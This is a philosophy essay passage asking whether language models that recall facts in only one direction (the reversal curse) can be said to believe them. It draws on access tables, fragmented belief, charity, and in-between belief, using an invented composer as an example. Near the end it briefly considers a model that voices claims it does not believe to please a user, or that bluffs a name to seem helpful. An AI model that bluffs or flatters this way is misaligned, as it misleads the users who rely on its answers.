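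Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Both groups most widely accepted the definitions based on justified true belief and on true belief that comes from intellectual virtue. Neither definition requires a believer to accept every consequence. Among the philosophers, 60% disagreed with the definition based on Austin. But the survey didn't explain what each definition implies about consequences, so the answers are weak evidence about whether people would accept premise 3.

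### Explicit and implicit belief

Requiring a believer to accept every consequence of their beliefs is too strict, but not requiring them to accept any would count the rat as a believer. The idea of tacit belief falls between the two. A person explicitly believes what their mind has stored, and tacitly believes only what they could quickly derive from it. This excludes most of the theorems that follow from the axioms of arithmetic, because they take too long to prove.

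By this standard, a model that has learned an isolated fact with the name first doesn't even implicitly believe the reverse, because the description alone doesn't lead it to recall the stored sentence. It may still explicitly believe the fact it learned, just as someone who fails to draw an easy conclusion doesn't believe the conclusion but may still believe the premise.

A model that finds the answer by a long search is harder to classify. Stich discusses an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs, one retouched to make the pupils larger. The men found the retouched one more attractive but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks such a question would lead them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name would bring out a belief she already had. Gemini's search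 for the free-diver partly resembles each case. The answer is new to the model, but each step of the search uses a fact that the model could already recall when given a name.

People who think the model has one belief with one-way access might say that something blocks recall in the reverse direction. Stich allows that a state might count as a belief if some mechanism actively blocks a person's access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. However, nothing seems to block reverse recall in an ordinary language model. Training on the forward order never taught the model to recall the fact in reverse. Stich is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are inaccessible by nature, but a one-way fact doesn't fit that description either, because the model can still recall it when given the name.

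Someone who accepts premise 2 can't use the reply from implicit belief, because that reply treats the forward and reverse facts as different things to believe. They can still hold that the model has one belief that it can access in only one direction, so neither view implies that the model has no belief.

Premise 3 is still plausible for a state that does only one thing, such as the rat's aversion or a child's half of a rhyme. It may also hold for the description-first facts that Lin and colleagues studied, if their models could do little more with them than produce a name. But the reversal curse alone doesn't show that a fact belongs in this category. A more direct test would be to teach a current model invented facts with the name first, then ask it questions like the four in the table. If the model could recite the facts but failed all four, premise 3 would be a good reason to deny that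 it believed them. If it failed only the last, it could use what it had learned much as people use their beliefs, except when nothing prompted it to recall the name.

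## Belief that depends on the question asked

Someone who has written the word "deny" hundreds of times may get stuck when a friend asks for a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y. On hearing the answer, they agree at once and may say they already knew it. They did know it, since they could spell the word all along, but the question didn't bring it to mind.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, discuss a harder version that asks for an English word ending in M-T. They base it on a "deny" example that Lawrence Powers published in 1978. The answer is "dreamt", and Elga and Rayo argue that people who find it learn nothing new about the word, but that information they already had becomes available for a new purpose. Some philosophers would say that the solver also gains new information, but Elga and Rayo doubt this.

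This puzzle gives the best support for the view that a model has one belief that it can access in only one direction. People learn to spell by going from words to letters, much as GPT-3 learned about some invented people by going from their names to their descriptions. Hardly anyone practises going from the last three letters to the word, so people may have no direct link in that direction. We would still say that they believe "deny" ends in E-N-Y. If so, someone can have the belief without the reverse link. A person can also solve the puzzle by putting A, B, C and then D in front of E-N-Y, much as Gemini searched for the free-diver.

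The puzzle doesn't refute premise 3, because people use their belief about how "deny" ends when they do many other things, such as writing letters, correcting typing errors and finishing crosswords. It shows that people can fail to use a belief in one task while still using it in many others.

Someone might reply that a person who can't answer the question believes the answer but doesn't know it. Castañeda (1979), in *The Theory of Questions, Epistemic Powers, and the Indexical Theory of Knowledge*, adopts what he calls the Plato-Powers principle, that knowing something involves a power to answer questions. He treats this power as separate from belief and thinks that what counts as knowing varies with context. On this view, a model could believe that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" and count as knowing it in some contexts but not in others.

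### Divided beliefs

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, but he had never put them together. He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he had combined the three, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

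Robert Stalnaker had another reason to divide a person's beliefs into separate states. If the beliefs form a single set of possible situations, the person believes everything that follows from them, which nobody does. In 1984 Stalnaker suggested that a person can be in several belief states at once, and that they believe something if at least one of these states entails it.

Lewis accepted a similar rule. A conclusion drawn from two premises may belong to no fragment, because the premises may be in different ones. An inference from a single premise can't mix fragments, and "the composer is Hawthorne" follows from "Hawthorne is the composer" alone. Lewis was also inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from it. If so, no fragment could contain the fact without its reversal, and fragmentation doesn't support the view that these are two beliefs. It can still explain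 the failure to recall the reversal, because the fragment containing the fact may be inactive when someone asks the reverse question.

Wolfgang Schwarz says in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that an interpretationist can call a person's beliefs fragmented only if the best explanation of the person's behaviour involves a certain belief in some contexts but not in others. It isn't enough that the brain stores the beliefs in different places. Schwarz agrees that many failures to use information are problems of access rather than ignorance, as when a chess player overlooks an easy checkmate, but he considers dividing beliefs into fragments a crude simplification.

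*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. On that approach, someone can fail to think of "deny" from its letters without having divided beliefs, because getting from the letters to the word takes more work than getting from the word to the letters. This approach may fit language models better than fragmentation does, since a model can sometimes answer a reverse question by searching through names.

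### A table in place of a list

Elga and Rayo describe a case very close to the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, says he knows this, and can't come up with the name. He could deliver a letter addressed to her but couldn't greet her by name through her door.

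An ordinary list of Jack's beliefs seems to predict that he can answer both questions if it includes the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if it doesn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that to describe his mind, we also have to say when the information is available to him.

They do this with an access table, which has two parts.

- An elicitation condition is a situation in which an agent has a choice to make, such as how to answer a particular question.
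- For each condition, the table gives the information that is accessible to the agent in it, where "accessible" means immediately available.

The information may be false, and the agent need not have stored it in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy with buying books. If a book arrives quickly, the buyer may not care whether it came from a warehouse or the seller printed it on demand.

One could instead say that Jack has no belief about his neighbour until a question prompts him to form one. Elga and Rayo ask what it was about Jack before the question that let him answer it so easily, when another question would have stumped him. If nothing in his mind explains this, his memories are not part of his mental state, which is hard to accept. If his memories explain it, we still need something like an access table to say which questions bring them back.

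If the table had a separate row for every possible wording, it would only list what the agent does, but rows that are too broad would hide differences such as the one between Jack's two answers. Elga and Rayo look for conditions that are fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible and coarse enough to describe it systematically.

### A table for one invented fact

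Suppose a model has learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but only from texts that put his name first. Its access table would look roughly like this.

| Situation | Information accessible | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question gives Hawthorne's name and asks what he is known for. | Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". | The right description |
| The question gives the description and asks for the name. | Nothing about who composed it | A wrong name, or none |
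| The question gives the description and four names. | Usually, that Hawthorne composed it | Usually Hawthorne |
| The prompt states the fact and then asks who the composer is. | Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". | Hawthorne |

The model may reach the answer in the third row by recalling what it learned about each name. The information can still count as accessible in the table, however the model produced the answer, provided that it answered immediately. If the model searches through names for a long time before answering, it may eventually find Hawthorne, but the information was not accessible in Elga and Rayo's sense when the question was asked.

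The table can also be used to predict how the model will act. Suppose an AI agent built on this model is writing concert publicity. If it has to list Hawthorne's works, it will include "Abyssal Melodies". If it has to invite the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" to the concert, it won't be able to name Hawthorne. If it is given a guest list of four people that includes Hawthorne, it will probably pick the right one.

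If we replace the table with the statement that the agent believes Hawthorne composed the piece, we would wrongly expect it to send him the invitation. If we say that it doesn't believe this, we would wrongly expect it to leave the piece off the list of his works.

Saying that the model has "one belief with one-way access" is better but leaves out which questions the model can answer. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse, picking beardless men and describing a bearded one. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what each will do. Similarly, two models can both have one-way access to the same fact about Hawthorne but answer different questions. A model that learned the fact with his name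 first can say what he is known for, while one that learned it with the description first can say who composed the piece.

An intermediate degree of belief would not repair the loss. In the version of the theory that Elga and Rayo prefer, each row contains a full set of credences, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value by the credences in the current row. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs half a point, and passing earns nothing. An agent whose credence in its best answer is p can expect

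p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

points from answering, so it should answer if p is above 1/3. On the forward question, a credence of 0.95 gives an expected score of about 0.93. On the reverse question, an agent that spreads its credence evenly over thirty names has p = 1/30 and an expected score of −0.45, so it should pass. A single credence of 0.5 for both questions would give 0.25 and wrongly predict that the agent will answer both.

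This calculation describes a rational agent, but GPT-3 often gave a wrong name when a rational agent would have passed. For such a model, the table may be a better guide to what information the model has than to what the model will do.

### Whether the entries are beliefs

We could draw up an access table for Otto's telephone directory too. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with reverse phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. Lewis applied his account of fragments to data banks and encyclopedias as well as to people. So neither theory implies that something has beliefs just because it stores information that is easier to find in some ways than in others.

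Elga and Rayo reply that an access table predicts behaviour only for agents that use their information to further their goals, which a phone book doesn't do. An AI agent that decides whom to invite comes closer to meeting this condition than a model that only continues text. The defence of one-way belief therefore assumes that the model can have beliefs. If it can, an access table can describe a belief that the model can reach from only one direction, but the table can't show that the model can have beliefs in the first place.

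The proposal might also count too many things as beliefs. If a model believed anything that appeared in any row of its table, it would believe any claim that someone could put in a prompt.

Norby's *Against fragmentation* makes a similar point with an example based on Stalnaker's work. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but for a few minutes I act as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. If believing something only required acting as if it were true in some circumstances, there would be no difference between believing it and playing along. Language models play along readily, for instance when a user asks for a story in which Barrington wrote Hawthorne's music.

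Elga and Rayo avoid this problem because they reject the rule that one row is enough for belief. They suggest attributing a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with that belief. The fourth row of Hawthorne's table is then weak evidence of belief, since the prompt supplies the fact. The first row is stronger evidence because it covers many wordings and tasks, and the third adds some support. But Elga and Rayo don't say how much behaviour is enough, and they doubt that any simple rule could specify it.

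Norby's other objection is that fragments don't explain anything. According to the theory, Lewis acts on his belief about the railroad on one occasion and not on another because the fragment containing it is active only on the first. But Norby argues that a fragment is active just when, and because, its beliefs guide behaviour. The explanation then amounts to saying that Lewis acts on the belief when he is disposed to act on it.

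We can give a better answer for the reversal curse because we can state the condition without mentioning the model's behaviour. The fact is accessible when the prompt contains the item that came first in training. Experiments tested this claim and could have shown it to be false. Norby anticipates such a reply and says that we no longer need fragments once we know the actual conditions for recall. That seems right if fragments are hidden parts of a mind. The objection is weaker against an access table, which only lists the conditions and the information accessible under each.

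We can also use a table to compare minds that work very differently. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens from many species and note that two of them might have the same information in the same condition even if their brains had nothing in common. By this standard, Jack and the model have much the same pattern of access, since each can get from the name to the description but not from the description to the name.

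### Recognising the answer

Unlike GPT-3, which showed no trace of the reversed facts, Jack says "I know this" before he can recall the name, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. The person looking for a word ending in E-N-Y is a closer match to the model, because they may have no sense that they know the answer and might sincerely say that there is no such word.

That person recognises "deny" as soon as they hear it, but they can confirm the answer by spelling the word and checking how it ends, so their recognition doesn't have to come from a hidden connection from the letters to the word. They learned the spelling in that direction, from word to letters. A model could likewise confirm that Hawthorne is the composer by starting with his name and recalling the description. If checking an answer this way is enough to show that the person believed it all along, it is some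 evidence that the model did too. A critic who dismisses the model's success as a match computed from the options has to explain why the same account of the human case doesn't count against the person's belief.

One reason might be that the person does more than check. They remember using the word, so they can tell that they knew the spelling before the friend mentioned it. A model that replies "Yes, I knew that" may only be producing a common phrase. To find out, researchers could tell a model some facts it had learned in training and some new ones, and ask which it already knew. If it could tell them apart even when each statement put the description first, it would have something like the person's recognition. If it claimed to have known all of them, its agreement would not be evidence of what it had learned.

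Even a good result would leave some doubt, because the statement would contain Hawthorne's name, which the model could use to recall the description. But the test would show whether the model can confirm a fact from its own weights or accepts it because a user has stated it. We need that distinction to tell belief from playing along.

### How small a fragment can be

Elga and Rayo take no position on how a mind stores its information. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that human memory consists of separate data structures, which the mind can access independently. People usually revise one fragment at a time, and several fragments may contain copies of the same belief. A contradiction within a fragment triggers a revision, but one between fragments can last.

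Bendaña and Mandelbaum take some of their evidence from a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which people read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the next one withdrew the claim. Over 90% of these readers later recalled the correction. Yet 90% of those who had seen a correction still mentioned the materials in their answers, for example by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the readers believed both the claim and its correction, and that different questions accessed different fragments. But the readers may have had no better explanation for the fumes. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, people can resemble an edited model that gives the new answer to a forward question and the old answer to its reverse.

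Their account of how the mind finds a fragment fits the reversal curse even better. Each fragment has a heading, and what a person sees or hears sets off a search through the headings, not the contents. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert stores it under the café's name, and will remember it faster after a reminder of the café. If "Uriah Hawthorne" were a heading and "composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" were filed under it, a question containing only the description would match no heading. For a fact learned with the description first, the description would be the heading.

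In people, however, the heading is usually the place or situation in which they learned something. Two words studied together would both be in the contents of the fragment, so there is no reason to expect recall to work better in one direction. When no heading matches, people may also search a fragment they used recently or the one with the most information. To explain the reversal curse this way, we would have to suppose that a model stores each invented person under a separate heading and can't search other fragments when no heading matches.

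Lewis's fragments couldn't contain a fact in only one direction, because they include everything that follows from their contents. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require only that a fragment be consistent, so theirs could consist of a single sentence such as "Hawthorne is the composer". But putting every one-way fact in its own fragment only redescribes the reversal curse. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes a general form of this problem, in which fragments risk being either too slight to explain much or in conflict with the evidence.

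Elga and Rayo don't need such small fragments, because each row of a table covers everything accessible in a given situation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they also assume local coherence, which guarantees that obvious logical information becomes available as the agent's attention shifts. The step from "Hawthorne is the composer" to "the composer is Hawthorne" is surely obvious, so a row that includes one should include the other. This fits a model's ability to reverse a fact it has just recited.

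Local coherence fits less well with the description-first facts in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where models could usually produce the right name but not pick it from a list. An access table can record this with a separate row for each form of the question, but it is strange for a believer to lose access to a fact when shown the answer. The more rows we add for such cases, the closer the table comes to a list of the model's responses, and the less reason we have to call what it describes a belief.

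## What an interpreter should say

Interpretationists ask whether attributing a belief makes the best sense of what a model does, so they don't need to know how it stores a fact. One-way recall makes their question hard to answer because the attribution fits only some of the model's answers. People also forget things, contradict themselves and miss obvious conclusions, so any usable standard for belief has to allow for some failures.

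### Charity, prediction and minimal rationality

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker utters a certain word whenever it rains, the interpreter will probably take it to mean "rain". It could instead mean "sunshine", if the speaker is wrong about the weather every time. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a view of this kind, on which to have a mind is to be interpretable against a background of rationality and truth.

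Suppose a chatbot says that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" whenever a question names him, but says "I don't know" when asked who composed the piece. The principle of charity is a reason to take the first answers at face value, as statements of a true belief. The second answer doesn't contradict them, but it needs explaining, because a speaker who believes something and wants to help would normally say it.

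Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Grzankowski and colleagues note that, on such an undemanding account, even a chess computer might count as a believer.

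On Dennett's approach, whether the model has the belief may depend on which questions people ask. Suppose the fact that Hawthorne composed the piece matters on 100 occasions, and his name comes up on 80 of them. If we say simply that the model believes this fact, we predict its answers correctly 80 times, compared with 20 if we deny it. In a concert hall where people usually ask about pieces by title, the figures might be reversed, and denying the belief would predict better. Saying that the model has the belief but can't get from the piece to the name predicts its answers correctly every time in both settings. That description is a short version of Elga and Rayo's access table.

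Christopher Cherniak proposed a standard of minimal rationality, on which a believer must make some, but not all, of the obvious inferences from its beliefs. One missing inference therefore can't rule out a belief. A critic might object that this standard is too lenient, since no consequence of "Hawthorne is the composer" is more obvious than "the composer is Hawthorne". But models almost always make this inference when the first sentence is in the prompt. Their failures come from not recalling the sentence, so they reflect a problem with memory more than with rationality.

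### A gap and a contradiction

A chatbot that says "I don't know" has a gap in what it can tell us, but many models name someone instead. If a model says in one conversation that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" and in another that the composer is Daphne Barrington, it has contradicted itself, because the piece has only one composer and Hawthorne and Barrington are different people.

The contradiction is harder to interpret charitably than the missing answer. An interpreter can attribute a true belief to a speaker who sometimes fails to answer, but taking both of these answers at face value means also attributing a false belief that conflicts with the true one. If most of what a model said conflicted in this way, an interpreter would have very little basis for reading it charitably.

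The interpreter can avoid attributing false beliefs by treating the wrong name as a guess. A student who has to answer an exam question may write something without believing it. GPT-3's results on invented people suggest guessing, since it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. After fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. An interpreter who read a belief into each of those choices would have to attribute many false beliefs to the model. It is more charitable to say that the model favoured certain names and had no view about who fitted the description.

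Repeating the question helps to tell a guess from a mistaken belief. A model that names Barrington, then Xavier Pendleton, then someone else is probably guessing. If it names Barrington every time, across many wordings of the question, and only for this piece, an interpreter has strong reason to say that it believes Barrington wrote it.

Researchers could also offer the model a bet. Smolin and Wilder used bets among their questions, and they discuss a model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. Such a bet wins two units if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, so by the model's own estimate it is worth

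0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units.

A model that names Barrington but refuses to bet on it looks incoherent, though it might have been guessing. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches much less often in the most capable models. They also found that a weaker model's conflicting answers could sometimes reflect one underlying estimate that the model converted badly into numbers or choices.

These tests depend on measuring a model's confidence, which is difficult. Millière and Buckner report an argument that the three main methods, which are asking the model, checking its consistency over repeated attempts, and reading its output probabilities, are all unreliable. Smolin and Wilder are more optimistic about asking, at least for highly capable models, because the probabilities those models stated predicted their other answers fairly well.

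A gap that follows a rule is easier to accommodate than one that comes and goes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses when we can excuse a failure to act on a belief. Someone who believes the ice is thin would normally warn other skaters. If they stay silent because the sun has blinded them, or because they would enjoy watching the others fall in, their silence doesn't count against the belief. But if we excused every failure, we could attribute any belief to anyone, so Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse that would make the attribution useless.

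"The question didn't give his name" excuses far more failures than a blinding sun does. The attribution is still useful, because it predicts how the model will answer questions about Hawthorne in many wordings. We can also state the excuse before asking the question, so we aren't inventing it after each failure. Because the gap is predictable, it supports attributing some stable state to the model. It doesn't show that the state is a belief, since a vending machine that always rejects one kind of coin is just as predictable.

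### Belief or habit

One interpreter could say that a model with one-way recall believes that A is B but cannot retrieve A from B. Another could say that the model has a habit of continuing A with B. Both descriptions predict that the model will answer forward questions and fail reverse ones, so the reversal curse alone is not enough evidence to choose between them.

The sceptic's habit explanation is informative in a way that sceptical explanations of language models often aren't. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the general claim that models don't need beliefs because they only predict the next token. They reply that explaining a model's behaviour by next-token prediction may not compete with explaining it by beliefs, just as explaining a person's behaviour by neurons need not compete with explaining it by reasons. They also complain that the sceptical explanation is uninformative, because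 it fits whatever the model does. That complaint doesn't apply to the habit explanation. Anyone who thought that training on "A is B" created only a habit of continuing A with B would have expected the model to fail when given B. Someone who attributed a belief would probably have expected it to succeed.

To choose between the two descriptions, we need tests on which they disagree.

| Test | Belief without reverse retrieval | Narrow habit |
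|---|---|---|
| A forward question in new words | Right answer | Right only if the wording is close to the training text |
| A new task, such as drafting a letter to Hawthorne about a recording of his work | Uses the fact where it helps | Repeats the familiar description or leaves it out |
| Good evidence that Barrington wrote the piece | Changes its answers across tasks | Continues as before |
| A reverse question | No answer, or a guess | No answer, or a guess |

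On the first test, GPT-3 looks more like it has a belief than a narrow habit, because it often answered forward questions in wordings it had not been trained on. The experiments on invented celebrities provide less evidence about new tasks, since most of the prompts asked for a name or a description.

Smolin and Wilder tested new tasks more thoroughly, though with information in the prompt. They fitted their model of belief to some kinds of question and used it to predict answers to another kind, such as bets. They also fitted it to two of three fields and predicted decisions in the third. The fields included Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable language models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. A habit tied to one kind of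 request wouldn't explain the success with the capable models.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle that illustrates a narrow habit. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even in a version where the crash killed the mother, continuing a familiar pattern and ignoring what was in the question.

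People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. They may believe that it was Noah and still answer by following a familiar pattern. An answer that comes from habit therefore does not always show that a belief is missing.

Whether a model can change its mind is a harder test to apply. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it in response to strong contrary evidence, and that they ought to do so only if they can. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that a model can't change its mind after training, because its weights are fixed. They answer that models do adjust to information in a prompt, but they accept that Helton's argument might leave models with beliefs formed during a conversation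 and none stored in their weights.

Suppose a user shows a model good evidence that Barrington wrote "Abyssal Melodies". The model might agree and take this into account for the rest of the conversation, but credit Hawthorne again in the next one. We might say that it forgot its new belief, or that its answers about Hawthorne never expressed a belief that evidence could change.

A defender of the habit explanation can also describe a wider habit each time the model passes a test, first a habit of answering questions about Hawthorne in any wording, then of using the fact in new tasks, then of dropping it when the evidence changes. Eventually the habit description and the belief description predict the same behaviour. An interpretationist would then see nothing left to disagree about and would count the wide habit as a belief. *Superficialism About Belief* illustrates that, on Davidson's and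 Dennett's views, even a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who believed this. A representationalist would still want to know whether a representation caused the behaviour.

### One number or two

Smolin and Wilder's method could also help an interpreter decide how many beliefs to attribute. For each case, they infer a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a question j with two possible answers, they assume that

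logit P(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The number βⱼ measures how strongly the answer depends on the belief. We can adapt the formula to recall by letting z stand for how firmly the model believes a fact and replacing "yes" with "the right answer". One belief with one-way access would then mean, precisely, that for a fact learned with the name first, β is positive for the forward question and about zero for the reverse question. The chance of a right answer to the reverse question would stay about the same however firmly the model believed the fact.

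This picture doesn't fit a model that has learned some facts name first and others description first, unless believing a fact more firmly can make a right answer less likely. Such a model is good at describing the first group of people from their names but bad at naming them from their descriptions, and the reverse is true for the second group. Whichever group has the higher z, the model should be at least as good at both tasks for that group as for the other, but it is worse at one of them.

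The interpreter therefore needs a second number for each fact. It could be a separate degree of belief for each direction, which favours two beliefs, or a record of which way the model learned the fact, which favours one belief with a limit on how the model can retrieve it. The data would fit both. Smolin and Wilder added a second number in their own tests and found no detectable improvement, but each of their prompts already contained all the details of the case.

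### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel would resist having to say either that the model has the belief or that it lacks it. A person may have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. This makes "believes" vague, like "tall", and in some cases it is not quite right either to apply the word or to withhold it.

One example is Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge anyway. He also asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

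Philosophers have given several accounts of such cases, though Schwitzgebel allows that their examples differed slightly. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Ben believes the bridge is closed, because belief shows in his considered responses and his driving is only habit. David Hunter's approach gives more weight to what Ben does, which implies that he believes the bridge is open. Darrell Rowbottom would say that Ben switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler that he has both at once. Schwitzgebel holds that Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, and that to describe him carefully we have to say what he does in which situations.

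Most of the same descriptions could apply to a model that credits Hawthorne on forward questions and Barrington on reverse ones. We could say that its belief changes with the question, that it has contradictory beliefs, or that it is in between believing and not believing. Zimmerman and Gendler's approach is harder to apply because it depends on a distinction between considered responses and habit. The nearest equivalent for a model may be the difference between answering after thinking and answering immediately.

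A model that merely fails to answer is more like Schwitzgebel's computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after printing, than like Ben, who acts as if the bridge were open. It is fair to call the computer stable if Schwitzgebel's son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print dissertation chapters. Similarly, someone writing a biography of Hawthorne could say that the model believes he composed "Abyssal Melodies", but that description would mislead someone trying to find out who composed the piece. Even if we know exactly when the model will fail, there may be no simple answer to whether it has the belief.

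A model's failure may affect every question that leaves out Hawthorne's name, which is a reason to say that the model only partly believes the fact. We aren't this cautious about a person who can't think of a word ending in E-N-Y. We say that they believe "deny" ends that way, because their failure affects very few situations. Schwitzgebel gives no cutoff between the two cases. Dispositions can be missing in many different ways, which is one reason to doubt that any single score could provide one.

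One can accept in-between cases of belief without accepting dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists can accept them too, because a representation may play only part of the role of a belief. This is easy to overlook when people talk of "belief boxes" that either contain a sentence or don't. Interpretationists can say that someone's behaviour fits the pattern for a belief to some extent.

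### What philosophers say about language models

In 2022, Shanahan warned about applying words such as "believes" to language models. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) treats such systems as "mind-like entities" that deserve serious philosophical attention, but it is about consciousness, so it doesn't amount to a change of mind about belief.

Hofweber and colleagues argue more directly that models have beliefs. In what they call the easiest argument, many models can say what the capital of France is, so we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The same argument would apply to GPT-4's answer about Tom Cruise's mother. Philosophers have questioned whether knowledge is a kind of belief since at least 1966, when Colin Radford described a hesitant quiz-taker who seems to know the answers without believing them. Hofweber and colleagues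 don't rely on the easiest argument alone, and they also ask what makes a representation a belief.

Millière and Buckner describe another argument, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. People constantly say that models answer questions, and they mean it literally. An answer makes sense as an action only if it comes from beliefs and intentions, so our grounds for saying that a model answered are also grounds for attributing those states to it. This argument supports taking forward answers at face value, but we can't use it to decide what to say when the same model can't answer the reverse question.

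Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a different ability. Models can apparently introduce names for new things, such as parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. They argue that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this ability more easily than the details of how the models work do, which an interpretationist should count as evidence that models have them. A model could have this ability and still have no belief about Hawthorne.

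Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest position, that our everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to models unless something defeats that reason. One possible defeater is an argument from failures to generalise, which they call the robustness strategy. According to this argument, a model with some capacity should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure at one of these tasks should make us less confident that the model has the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have another cause. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters.

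How the robustness strategy applies to the reversal curse depends on whether believing that A is B is enough for a model to produce A when given B. If it is, failing to produce A lowers our confidence that the model has the belief. The example of the person stuck on E-N-Y suggests that it isn't enough, because producing the word also takes a suitable cue. Grzankowski and colleagues don't discuss this application when they set out the strategy, and their examples don't settle whether belief is enough.

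Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They mention the reversal curse twice, first when discussing whether these representations combine as parts of sentences do, and then in a list of negative results. They describe it as a failure to understand "B is A", which isn't quite accurate, since models handle that sentence well when it is in the prompt. They suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. They don't say whether a model with one-way recall has the belief.

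They think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest in reply that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a model might have stable beliefs and goals, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

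Neither reply fits the reversal curse well. The failure recurs in every new conversation that starts with the reverse question, so dividing the model into many agents doesn't remove it. A model could hide the right name to please a user only if it had the name available, and the comparison of probabilities in GPT-3 showed no sign of that. Bluffing is more likely, since a model can name someone to seem helpful without having any view about who the right person is. One-way recall is also fairly stable, since rewording a question usually matters much less than whether it gives the name or the description.

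Chalmers avoids part of the dispute with quasi-beliefs, which require only behaviour that can be interpreted as a believer's. The reply to the objection that models behave too erratically for this is that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if models lack them in areas where they are inconsistent. An interpreter can therefore treat cases of one-way recall differently. A model that names Hawthorne's composition whenever his name is in the prompt, and otherwise answers that it doesn't know, is consistent but limited. The case for a quasi-belief that Hawthorne composed the piece is much weaker if the model also confidently attributes it to Barrington.
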